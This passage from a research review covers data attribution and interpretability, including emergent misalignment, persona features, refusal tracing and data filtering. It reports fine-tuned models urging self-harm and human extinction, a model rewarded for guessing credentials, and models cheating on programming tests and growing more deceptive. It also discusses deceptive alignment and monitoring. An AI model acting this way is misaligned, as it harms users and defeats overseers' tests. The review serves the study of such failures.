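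Truong measured reproducibility for a different kind of response, using a small transformer that learned addition modulo 97 (addition that wraps around to 0 at 97). Starting from each of 114 checkpoints, Truong continued training three times with a temporary increase in weight decay and three times without, and recorded the difference in test loss. The measure of reproducibility is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}+\sigma^2_{\text{continuation}}}$$

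$\rho$ is close to 1 if most of the variation comes from differences between checkpoints, and close to 0 if most comes from differences between repeated continuations of the same checkpoint. It was 0.93 after 500 steps, 0.59 after 1,000 and 0.53 after 2,000. It fell because the noise from continued training grew faster than the differences between checkpoints, which did not fade.

This is a reason for caution about long-range predictions, but not direct evidence against susceptibilities, because Truong changed the optimizer's settings rather than the data and measured the whole network's performance rather than a component's. Wang and Murfet's retraining experiments are more relevant. They used susceptibilities measured on one language model to change which heads formed in newly trained ones, so the scores carried over to other runs.

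*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar success outside language. The researchers trained a transformer to generate grids in which filled squares form a connected path from bottom to top. Susceptibilities for the squares that had to be filled to complete a path suggested that this rule would be easier to learn from sparser grids. When they retrained models, a bias toward sparse grids sped up learning and a bias toward dense grids slowed it.

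For now, the larger obstacle is probably the amount of computation required. Scoring the tokens for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the computation needed to train the 3-million-parameter model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, but they have not yet tested the method on one. The method in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* takes far less computation. Tracing a head in OLMo-2-7B took 384 GPU-hours, though the study did not retrain that model to check the results.

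### Tracing refusal to 200 fine-tuning pairs

Researchers have not agreed on a circuit for refusal, so there is no single component whose parameters could go into the formula. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* instead fits a simple rule that predicts refusal from the model's features, then estimates how each training example would change that rule.

The study used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters, and a sparse autoencoder on one of its middle layers. Of the autoencoder's 12,288 features, it kept the 75 whose average activity differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. Let $X$ hold the activity of these features on several thousand prompts, and let $Y$ hold the log-probability that the model's answer begins with "I can't". The rule is a set of weights, one per feature:

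$$W = U^{-1}X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda I$$

This is ordinary linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The fine-tuning data were 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 harmless requests with helpful answers. For each pair, the study took one training step on that pair alone and measured how the features ($\Delta X$) and the refusal probabilities ($\Delta Y$) changed on the other prompts. The resulting change in the rule is approximately

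$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\left(\Delta X^\top Y + X^\top\Delta Y - \Delta U\,W\right)$$

where $\Delta U$ is the change in $U$ caused by $\Delta X$. This separates two ways in which an example can act. It can change how the model represents a prompt, or it can change how readily the model refuses a prompt that it represents much as before. One feature that responds to requests about religious and ethnic groups became more closely associated with refusal after training on either kind of pair. Both kinds changed its activity by similar amounts, but the refusals raised the probability of refusing by more, so they had a larger effect on the rule.

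Training examples often affected features that had little to do with their content. Training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog linked refusal more strongly to violent scenes, as expected, but also to religious groups and demeaning stereotypes. It also pushed a feature for copyright questions toward compliance. A refusal of a sexual question mainly affected a feature for ordinary requests for information, so it may have taught the model to be less helpful in general.

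The rule only roughly describes the model. On an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse in 69.6 percent of cases, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 68.0 percent. It improved more on the baseline for a set of harmful prompts of which the model refused half, where it was right in 63.9 percent of cases against a baseline of 50 percent. The method misses any influence that doesn't pass through the 75 features, as well as refusals that use other wording. Because it tests each pair separately, it also can't detect redundancy among the 200.

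To test whether the scores were useful, the study fine-tuned the model on all 200 pairs and on two smaller sets. One left out pairs that an automatic rule flagged as affecting the wrong features, and the other left out pairs that a person judged misdirected after looking at the features they affected most. A judge model then graded the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below follow from the study's reported precision and recall.

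| Fine-tuning data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 |
| Without automatically flagged pairs | 96 | 36 |
| Without pairs rejected by a person | 96 | 28 |

Fine-tuning on just 200 pairs made the model refuse far more harmless requests. One likely reason is that the study put "I can't provide this" in front of every refusal. Kim and Kim found that a shared opening in the safety answers makes false refusals more common. Removing the pairs that a person rejected cut false refusals by about a quarter, and the model refused only one fewer harmful request.

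But the study did not compare this with removing the same number of pairs at random, and it used a single seed. The three training sets also differed in size and in their balance of refusals and helpful answers. If the reviewer rejected mostly refusals, removing the same number of refusals at random might have worked as well. Some prompts may have been used both to choose the pairs and to test the result, since the two sets of prompts came from overlapping pools. To connect the data to the mechanism, researchers would need to add random removals with the same balance of refusals and helpful answers, then ablate the most affected features in each retrained model to see whether the difference in false refusals disappears.

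## Emergent misalignment: bad fine-tuning examples, or a persona learned earlier?

Training a model on refusals makes it refuse more, but in emergent misalignment the resulting behavior doesn't resemble the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity.

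The training examples contain nothing like these answers. On the data account, the bad examples made the model harmful, and the task is to find which ones mattered. On the component account, the model had already learned to represent malicious characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning strengthened one of these representations, called a persona.

Researchers usually measure the behavior by its misalignment rate. They ask the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. In the original scheme, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues argue that this single number hides large differences between models. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors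 separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same misalignment rate could differ greatly in which of these behaviors had increased. Some of the differences may be noise, because they trained each combination of model and dataset only once. Still, two studies that both report a rate of 20 percent may be explaining different behaviors.

### The evidence for the training examples

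The simplest evidence for the data account comes from changing the fine-tuning examples. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) note in *Follow the Gradient* that in the original experiments, neither secure code nor insecure code presented as teaching material had the same effect as insecure code without that framing. Since the teaching examples still contained insecure code, the effect seems to depend on what an answer implies about whoever would give it, so even this evidence hints at a persona.

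The effect isn't limited to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. In datasets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers, subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment when it made up a quarter of the data, while insecure code had a mild effect at three-quarters.

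The bad examples don't contribute equally. In the experiments by Paulo and colleagues on bad career advice, deleting the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate by only about 5 points, but the choice of examples mattered much more when they trained on small subsets. One selection of 5 percent of the data, about 300 examples, gave a rate of up to 60 percent, and another gave only 20 percent. When they repeated examples to keep the number of updates constant, the top 1 percent alone recovered most of the misalignment, and the bottom 1 percent caused very little. A few dozen examples can therefore be enough to cause most of the misalignment, yet removing them along with hundreds of others changes little, as we would expect if the data were redundant.

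Why some examples are more influential than others is less clear. One high-ranking answer told a job seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. A low-ranking one recommended beginner Excel classes to an analyst who wanted a rigorous course on risk. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but choosing examples by these traits changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. Influential examples may have more effect partly because they teach the narrow task better. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice a little under 80 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for models trained on the full dataset.

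The rankings also depend on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. So an example's effect depends on what the model has already learned as well as on the example's text, as the component account would predict.

Reddy and colleagues looked for a direct link between the code and the harmful answers. They took two models misaligned by insecure code and compared the gradients of their harmful answers to non-coding questions with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A random insecure example was closer to the harmful answers than a random secure one 86.5 percent of the time in the Mistral model and 60.4 percent in the Qwen model, the latter not far above the 50 percent expected by chance.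 Insecure code and harmful advice therefore push the parameters in somewhat similar directions, even though the texts have almost nothing in common. But Reddy and colleagues did not retrain these models without the closest code examples. The similarity also fits the component account, because two updates would be similar if both strengthened the same persona.

They did test the method by retraining, but on a different problem. They removed a fifth of the examples from a general fine-tuning dataset of 939,343, choosing those whose gradients most resembled the gradients of unsafe answers. An attack designed to make a small Qwen model comply with harmful requests then succeeded 37 percent of the time, down from 47.7 percent. Removing the fifth that a judge model considered least safe left the success rate at 47.3 percent, so reading the examples was a poor way to find the ones that weakened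 the model's safety.

### The evidence for a persona

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o as it was after pretraining, so the features describe concepts the model learned before any fine-tuning. They compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data, kept 1,000 features with large increases, and steered the model with each one. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly.

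The strongest of the ten features, called the toxic persona, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters in web text and on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a role to play. Adding this feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

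Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters. When the fine-tuning data contain bad advice, strengthening a malicious character makes that advice more likely and so lowers the loss. The character's other habits then appear on other topics. Reddy and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues that may explain why the model doesn't just learn the narrow habit. Becoming generally harmful seems to be a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than becoming harmful in one domain.

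Several findings support this explanation. Across the main fine-tuning datasets, the increase in the toxic persona's activity was enough to distinguish every misaligned model from the aligned ones. Misalignment also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model has no bad examples to copy and only receives scores for its own answers. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring misalignment back close to zero.

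*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment training. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Losing refusal training therefore can't be the whole explanation, though this version may have learned good behavior from other parts of its training.

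A single persona doesn't fully explain the misbehavior either. Fine-tuning on insecure code, obviously bad advice and subtly bad advice led to different mixtures of misbehavior, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of any single feature. Steering toward the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which came from a feature for sarcasm and satire.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. They fine-tuned versions of each model separately on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and other versions on good advice. They then steered the models trained on good advice with one feature at a time, counting only settings that left at most 10 percent of the answers incoherent. The table gives the range across the three kinds of advice and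 the result for the best feature.

| Model | Misaligned after fine-tuning | Misaligned when steered with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21–27% | 16% |

In the two Gemma models, steering with a single feature had more effect than fine-tuning on thousands of bad answers. The strongest Gemma 3 feature responds to attempts to switch the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Vetter and colleagues picked 126 candidates by hand from the features that had changed most, and 25 of them caused misalignment. As a control, they steered three of the models with random features from the same lists, which almost never caused misalignment.

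The size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning did not predict how well steering with that feature worked. This need not count against the component account, because the features that fine-tuning strengthens most need not matter most. A feature's contribution should depend on its shift multiplied by its effect per unit of shift. If one feature shifts by 5 and adds 1 point of misalignment per unit, and another shifts by 1 and adds 10 points per unit, the second contributes twice as much.

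If steering with a feature causes misalignment, the feature is sufficient to produce it, but the fine-tuned model may not rely on that feature. Subtracting the feature from a misaligned model is a better test, and the results were mixed. Subtracting the strongest Gemma 3 feature lowered misalignment from 35 to 5 percent after medical fine-tuning, but only from 25 to 16 percent after legal fine-tuning. Subtracting another feature, related to AI colonization, brought misalignment below 10 percent after all three kinds of fine-tuning, although steering with that feature caused much less misalignment. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had suppressed could also reduce misalignment. In Llama, strengthening a feature for statements about the assistant's role cut misalignment after medical fine-tuning from 23 to 2 percent. This is useful for controlling a model, but a strong enough push toward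 ordinary assistant behavior might hide misalignment whatever its cause.

### Tracing persona features to web pages

If the personas come from pretraining, some of the pretraining text presumably taught them. Vetter and colleagues looked for that text in a sample of one million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each of 23 features that caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activity in each one. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic or mocking opinion pieces on many subjects.

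The paper calls this data attribution, but it does not measure influence. A feature's activity on a document shows that the trained model recognizes something in the text, not that the document helped to create the feature. A short review quoting a film villain could strongly activate a persona that the model had learned from thousands of novels. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* comes closer to measuring influence, because its scores for induction heads estimate how training on a text would change a component. The four models' pretraining data are also secret, so the researchers used a public collection as a proxy, and it is unknown whether the models saw these documents.

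Vetter and colleagues then tested whether the documents could cause misalignment. They fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for each of its features, using the same generic request as the prompt for every document. The targeted feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. But the models' answers often looked like web pages, and the models showed no clear emergent misalignment. Raising a persona feature's average activity by this much is therefore not always enough to cause emergent misalignment.

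For three of the features, they built better training sets. They searched the top 50,000 documents for coherent texts with misaligned content and had a model write a question that each text could answer. In one version, GPT-4o-mini was told to edit the document lightly so that it read like an assistant's reply, while keeping its content and tone. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. They also repeated both versions with random documents. These are the misalignment rates for Gemma 3 at the highest learning rate, with the share of incoherent answers in brackets.

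| Training text | From top-ranked documents | From random documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents | 4.6% (32%) | 1.7% (37%) |
| New pairs written by a model | 10.4% (10%) | 4.0% (9%) |

The 4.6 percent is the highest rate from any of the edited human documents. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the text's topic is not sufficient and that the response format or the model's phrasing plays an important role, but they leave open which.

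The table overstates the difference between the two kinds of text, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. If we count only coherent answers, as Domingues and colleagues do, the misalignment rates for top-ranked documents are about 7 percent with human text and 12 percent with model-written text. With training at a tenth of the learning rate, model-written text produced no more misalignment than human text (2.1 and 2.5 percent of all answers, respectively).

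The question-and-answer format is also an unlikely explanation, because both rows of the table use it. The edited human documents were already paired with questions and reworded as replies. The difference is that a model wrote the second set from scratch, and it may have written more like an assistant, given more direct advice, or made the harmful message clearer.

The comparison between the columns has a different problem, which is that Vetter and colleagues scored the top-ranked documents for misaligned content while building the training sets but describe no such step for the random ones. Some of the difference between 10.4 and 4.0 percent could therefore come from that selection rather than from the persona feature. A better control would apply the same selection to random documents. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent. Top-ranked documents produced more misaligned answers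 in all four comparisons, across two models and two learning rates, and the combined odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times higher. But each model answered only eight questions, many times over, and the study used one seed, so the true uncertainty is larger than the reported confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.5.

The model-written pairs also worked across models. Gemma 2 reached 10.8 percent when trained on pairs based on Gemma 3's feature, more than with pairs based on its own. What a model learns from the pairs is evidently not specific to the feature used to select them.

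Wang and colleagues had also found different results when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed human-written text: vulnerable functions from public code, wrong answers to math problems, and questions and answers with other flaws. Some of the resulting models were misaligned, but these were also incoherent. The coherent models gave misaligned answers less than 1 percent of the time, and the toxic persona was hardly active in them. After GPT-4o made minimal edits to four human-written datasets, models trained on them were less misaligned, apparently because they were more coherent. So model-written phrasing doesn't cause misalignment by itself. It may just let a model learn from the content without losing the ability to answer questions.

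### Ranking fine-tuning data by a persona

The web documents tell us little about which fine-tuning examples matter. Kowal and colleagues address that question with Concept Influence, which estimates how each example changes the activity of a persona vector $v$. If $a(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer on a test input $x$, then $v \cdot a(x)$ measures how active the persona is. Using this as the behavior measure in an influence function gives

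$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta)$$

(Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign, but keeping it makes the next steps easier to follow.)

They also show how this formula relates to the quick projection scores, which need no gradients. Let $J_x$ be the table of how much each activation on $x$ changes with each parameter, let $J_z$ be the same table for the training example, and let $g_z$ be the slope of the training loss with respect to the activations on $z$. By the chain rule,

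$$I_v(z) = -\,v^\top J_x\,H^{-1}J_z^\top\,g_z$$

Ignoring the curvature replaces $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix. Then replacing $J_xJ_z^\top$ with the identity as well leaves $-v\cdot g_z$, which no longer depends on the test input. Training moves the activations along $-g_z$, and Kowal and colleagues take this to be roughly the direction from the model's own answer $z'$ to the training answer $z$. That gives projection difference:

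$$v\cdot\big(a(z)-a(z')\big)$$

The vector filter, $v\cdot a(z)$, is projection difference without the term for the model's own answer. If the persona's activity is 2 on both a training answer and the answer the model would have given anyway, the vector filter gives a score of 2 and projection difference gives 0. Projection difference seems more sensible here, because the model has little new to learn from the example.

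For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, about the same as an ordinary influence function. Projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57. These times exclude computing the Hessian, which the gradient methods must do beforehand.

Removing $J_xJ_z^\top$ is probably the step that most weakens the explanation of emergent misalignment. This term describes how training on one text changes the activations on another. Replacing it with the identity assumes that a change in the activations on a training example carries over unchanged to every test question. But we are trying to explain how training on code carries over to questions about money or marriage. We should therefore expect projections to work when the training data resemble the test questions, and to be less reliable otherwise.

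This roughly fits Kowal and colleagues' retraining tests, in which the projections beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice but not on faulty math. A wrong sum doesn't sound evil, so the persona's activity on the text gives little sign that training on it could do harm. Concept Influence, which doesn't make the same assumption as the projections, did best on all four datasets with Qwen.

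Here too, a small share of the data was enough to cause most of the harm. Training on the top-ranked 10 to 20 percent could give Qwen a higher evil score than training on everything. The full insecure-code dataset gave a score of about 1 out of 100, while a subset selected by influence gave a score about ten times higher. On Llama, the same code caused no misalignment.

The results also depend on the trait. When the target was sycophancy instead of evil, both projection difference and Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets with Qwen, and projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to subtract what the model would have written anyway.

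### How closely the two rankings agree

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two accounts is the correlation between the scores that Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions give the same training examples. Kowal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, but not on the fourth, medical advice.

A correlation of 0.4 is low for two methods that use the same training gradients and Hessian approximation and differ only in the behavior measure. One measures the loss on particular harmful answers, and the other measures the persona's activity on those answers. Randomness alone probably would not lower the agreement this much, since Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs, though their models, data and scoring method were different.

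If the fine-tuning data acted only through this persona, and both scores were accurate, the two rankings should be much closer. Much of the data's effect may bypass the persona vector, or the loss on a few harmful answers may be a poor measure of misalignment. An example from Kowal and colleagues supports the second explanation. A model asked about revenge recommended a weapon, and its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The ordinary influence function picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence picked out data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

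Paulo and colleagues contrasted better and worse answers to the same question, which should reduce this problem. Kowal and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of the most evil answers, usually five. Their comparison may therefore understate how well influence functions can do, and the contrasting method might also agree better with Concept Influence, but neither group tested this.

The vector filter did best on OpenAssistant, the collection of real conversations. Training Qwen2-7B on the 5 percent that the filter ranked safest raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, the same as training on everything, but raised its evil score only about a sixth as much. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when very little data was kept, though the difference was within the margin of error, and did better when more than 10 percent was kept. But about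 2 to 3 percent of the conversations are openly toxic, so this mostly tests how well the methods find harmful text and is weaker evidence about why harmless-looking text can make a model harmful.

### Three ways to read the evidence

The two accounts fit together most naturally as stages of one process, in which bad examples strengthen personas and the personas produce harmful answers. This explains why the same examples affect models differently, why steering works in both directions, and why insecure code and harmful advice have similar gradients. It also fits a result from Wang and colleagues' mixed datasets, where the toxic persona's activity rose substantially when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in their tests. The rankings correlate modestly, and no single feature reproduces a fine-tuned model's behavior, which suggests that there are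 several personas or that some of the effect does not pass through personas.

The persona features could also be a symptom. Fine-tuning might make the model harmful through some other change, and the features might become more active in response. The simplest version of this explanation, in which the features just respond to harmful text the model has written, doesn't fit Vetter and colleagues' measurements, which they took on the prompts alone. But a feature can become more active without causing much. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o learned to cheat on programming tests. The toxic persona became more active and the model became more deceptive, but the model's score on the main misalignment test stayed at zero. They see this as a possible early warning, but it would also be compatible with a feature that tracks bad behavior without driving it.

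Interventions during training give better evidence about whether persona directions play a causal role, but the results conflict. Paulo and colleagues cite work by Casademunt and colleagues, who ablated selected concepts throughout fine-tuning. The models still learned the narrow task but showed less misaligned behavior, which is hard to explain if the concepts were only symptoms. Yet *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a case where steering away from the persona throughout training roughly doubled misalignment. The results may differ because steering adds a constant shift, which the optimizer can cancel by learning an opposite one. Ablation removes everything along the direction, so learning a shift along it has no effect.

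The third possibility is that how the examples are written matters more than their subject. Vetter and colleagues point out that, as far as they know, researchers have produced emergent misalignment only with model-written data or with reinforcement learning, where the model learns from text it wrote itself. But in the Gemma 3 results, choosing documents by topic made as much difference as changing who wrote the training text, and both comparisons are confounded. Good advice written by models hardly ever caused misalignment, so style alone can't be sufficient. More likely, the way an example is written affects how strongly its content influences the model. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that model-written examples are an efficient way to pick out that persona.

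The evidence best supports an explanation in successive stages, with several personas instead of one. The evidence is weakest for the claim that particular web pages created those personas, because nobody has changed the pretraining data and looked for a difference.

### Experiments that would separate them

Researchers could test whether the persona is a cause or a symptom of misalignment by fine-tuning one model on bad advice and another on good advice about the same questions, then ablating the persona features in both. Most of the difference in misalignment should disappear if the data act through these features, and remain if the features are symptoms. Ablating equally large sets of random features would show whether ablation just makes the model worse at answering. Because several features seem to be involved, researchers would have to ablate them together and check whether other features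 then produce the same behavior.

Researchers could add the data account by ranking the bad examples twice, by influence on misalignment and by influence on the persona features. Retraining without the top fifth of each list in turn would show which ranking better predicts the behavior. Examples in the top fifth of only one list would be the most informative. If removing those that score high only for misalignment makes the model safer but leaves the persona features just as active, the data must also affect the behavior through something other than those features.

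To test whether it matters who wrote the bad advice, researchers need people to answer the same questions that a model answers badly. The two sets of answers should be equally wrong, long and direct, and training should leave the resulting models equally coherent. Vetter and colleagues propose a similar comparison with human-written instructions. If the human answers cause as much misalignment as the model's, the earlier difference probably arose because web text is a poor match for a chat model.

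To find out whether the persona comes from pretraining, researchers would have to add or remove the suspected documents at that stage, then apply the same bad fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues say this was beyond their computing budget. The experiment could be feasible with a smaller model, provided that the smaller model also becomes misaligned.

In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues wrote that the competing explanations could not yet be tested against one another, because each is based on a different combination of models, data and training methods. Their benchmark provides a common way to measure the results, and 12 of the 13 datasets have a control consisting of good advice on the same prompts. Measuring each kind of misbehavior separately would help, since ablating a persona might stop a model from recommending crimes but leave its false medical advice unchanged.

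## Which account should guide which safety decision

Developers usually have to act before anyone has run such experiments. Suppose a company finds that fine-tuning has made its chat model give harmful advice. It could remove the suspected data and retrain, steer or edit the current model, monitor it, or delay its release, and it may have to tell a regulator what went wrong. Each choice depends on predicting what an intervention will do. The table pairs each decision with the most directly relevant account. These pairings are inferences from what the two methods measure, because no study has compared the accounts across all five decisions.

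| Decision | Intervention | Account that predicts the result | Test to pass first | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and retrain | Remove or relabel suspected examples | Data | Retraining without them has more effect than removing random examples | A wasted training run, and the behavior remains |
| Steer or edit | Change the current model's activations or parameters | Components | The change works on new prompts, beats random changes and lasts | The problem looks fixed but returns |
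| Monitor | Raise an alarm when a chosen signal appears | Components, used as a detector | Known rates of misses and false alarms on realistic inputs | Missed harm, or so many alarms that people ignore them |
| Release or hold | Give or refuse access | Neither alone; behavior on new inputs decides | The same audit finds flaws planted in similar models | Release of a harmful model, or delay of a safe one |
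| Report a cause | None directly, but rules or fixes may follow | Whichever account the claim is about | An intervention that matches the claim | Rules or fixes aimed at the wrong cause |

### Three views on where to start

One view is that developers should start with the data, because if they remove the examples that cause a behavior before they train the next model, they may not have to suppress it later. This doesn't change the model already in use, and it fails if the remaining data teach the same behavior.

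Another view is that safety decisions should start with the component account, because only it describes the model that is running now, while the training data describe its history. Behavior can also mislead. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioral safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. But a component account can be wrong or incomplete, because several circuits can pass the same tests.

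On the third view, neither account should guide a safety decision until an intervention based on it changes the model's behavior on new inputs. Nanda and colleagues defend a version of this in their work on pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by their success on tasks chosen to stand in for the real goal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reply in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail on the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which have failed when the inputs changed.

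Behavior on new inputs is the right test for both accounts, but it is least reliable when a model behaves differently in tests than in use. It also doesn't show which intervention to try, so a developer still needs one of the accounts to choose one. Which account to use depends on the decision.

### Filtering the data and training again

Filtering has worked well for specialized knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A gentler version, used in the last stage of training, applied a classifier to those documents and kept the harmless ones. They trained all the models on the same number of tokens, about 550 billion,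 and the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation.

On the standard test, which has four options per question, always picking the longest answer is right 46 percent of the time. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of unrelated knowledge. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, whereas protections added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

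This is good evidence that removing data can prevent a model from learning something. It is weaker evidence for data attribution, because O'Brien and colleagues chose documents by topic, not influence. We would need separate evidence to trust attribution methods as much. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, found that no method was best on every task and that performance was sensitive to how the task was evaluated.

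Unlike removing true documents, adding false ones did not help. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the biology texts with errors, then mixed the altered texts into the last stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the models became more familiar with biology in general.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering pretraining data works for knowledge, which depends on precise facts in a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Two other groups had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to attack afterward. The weak effects that Rosser and Lee found for broad habits fit this pattern.

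But filtering can change a propensity if the model learns it directly from the data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, studied an unplanned flaw in OLMo 2 7B. After training on pairs of answers, one marked as preferred, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers identified the direction in the activations that separated complying from refusing. They ranked the 378,000 pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched that direction.

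Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful answers by 63 percent, without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Ranking the pairs with a gradient method or a language model judge led to smaller cuts, although both did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Many of the top pairs seemed to have the wrong answer marked as preferred. Swapping the labels instead of deleting the pairs cut harmful answers by 78 percent but slightly lowered math performance.

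Twenty language models had written the training answers, and the best result came from leaving out the four worst models, which cut harmful answers by 84 percent. This suggests that a developer should test a coarser explanation, such as a bad source, as well as a list of bad examples. It doesn't show that the source matters more than the individual examples, because leaving out four models probably removed far more than 30,000 pairs.

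In this case, a direction from inside the model better identified which data to remove. Kowal and colleagues found the same for most of their fine-tuning datasets. Scoring all the pairs was also cheaper with the direction, at about \$30 once the researchers had it, compared with \$320 for the gradient method and \$500 for the judge. The component account can therefore help with a data decision if retraining confirms the ranking.

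Companies also trace bad behavior to training without computing any influence scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports on pre-release tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. It describes computer tasks that accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials during reinforcement learning. Related cheating then appeared in tasks held out of training. Anthropic audited every task of this type and removed the faulty ones from future training runs. The faulty tasks are a plausible cause and removing them is sensible, but it doesn't change the model already trained on them.

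### Changing the model already in use

To change a trained model, a developer needs to know which activations or parameters to alter. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering training data with circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a trained model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations. In ordinary tests, the two worked about equally well. But when they then fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge.

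How durable an edit must be depends on who can alter the model. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose parameters are public, and nobody can recall the copies. If a company hosts the model and controls all further training, a less durable edit may be enough, as long as the company repeats its tests after every update.

Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models could use the abstract because they could still understand facts they hadn't been trained on. Models with circuit breaking mostly could not use it. Combining both protections gave the best overall results, though none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with an abstract in the prompt. The two methods covered different weaknesses, so a developer who has the resources for both has little reason to use only one.

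Steering a model has to meet a lower standard than fully explaining it. Joshi and colleagues point out that if adding a direction reliably changes behavior, researchers have found a way to control the model. This doesn't show that the model uses the direction to represent honesty or refusal, because the direction may mix several concepts. Control may be enough for a developer who only wants fewer harmful answers in the short term.

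An intervention on a model's internals has to work outside the prompts used to find it, and subtracting a persona feature from Gemma 3 worked much better after medical fine-tuning than after legal fine-tuning. Deleting a component that looks unnecessary is also risky, because it may be offsetting the effect of another component.

### Monitoring for signs of trouble

A monitor needs a signal that reliably accompanies the problem but doesn't have to cause it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found such signals in GPT-2-small on the task with Mary and John. Fifteen sparse autoencoder features each responded strongly to a particular name, but with all fifteen ablated, the model still chose the right name 98 percent of the time. When Munigety reworded the prompts or changed the names, the features' effects on the output weakened considerably, even where they still fired as before.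 A feature can therefore be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

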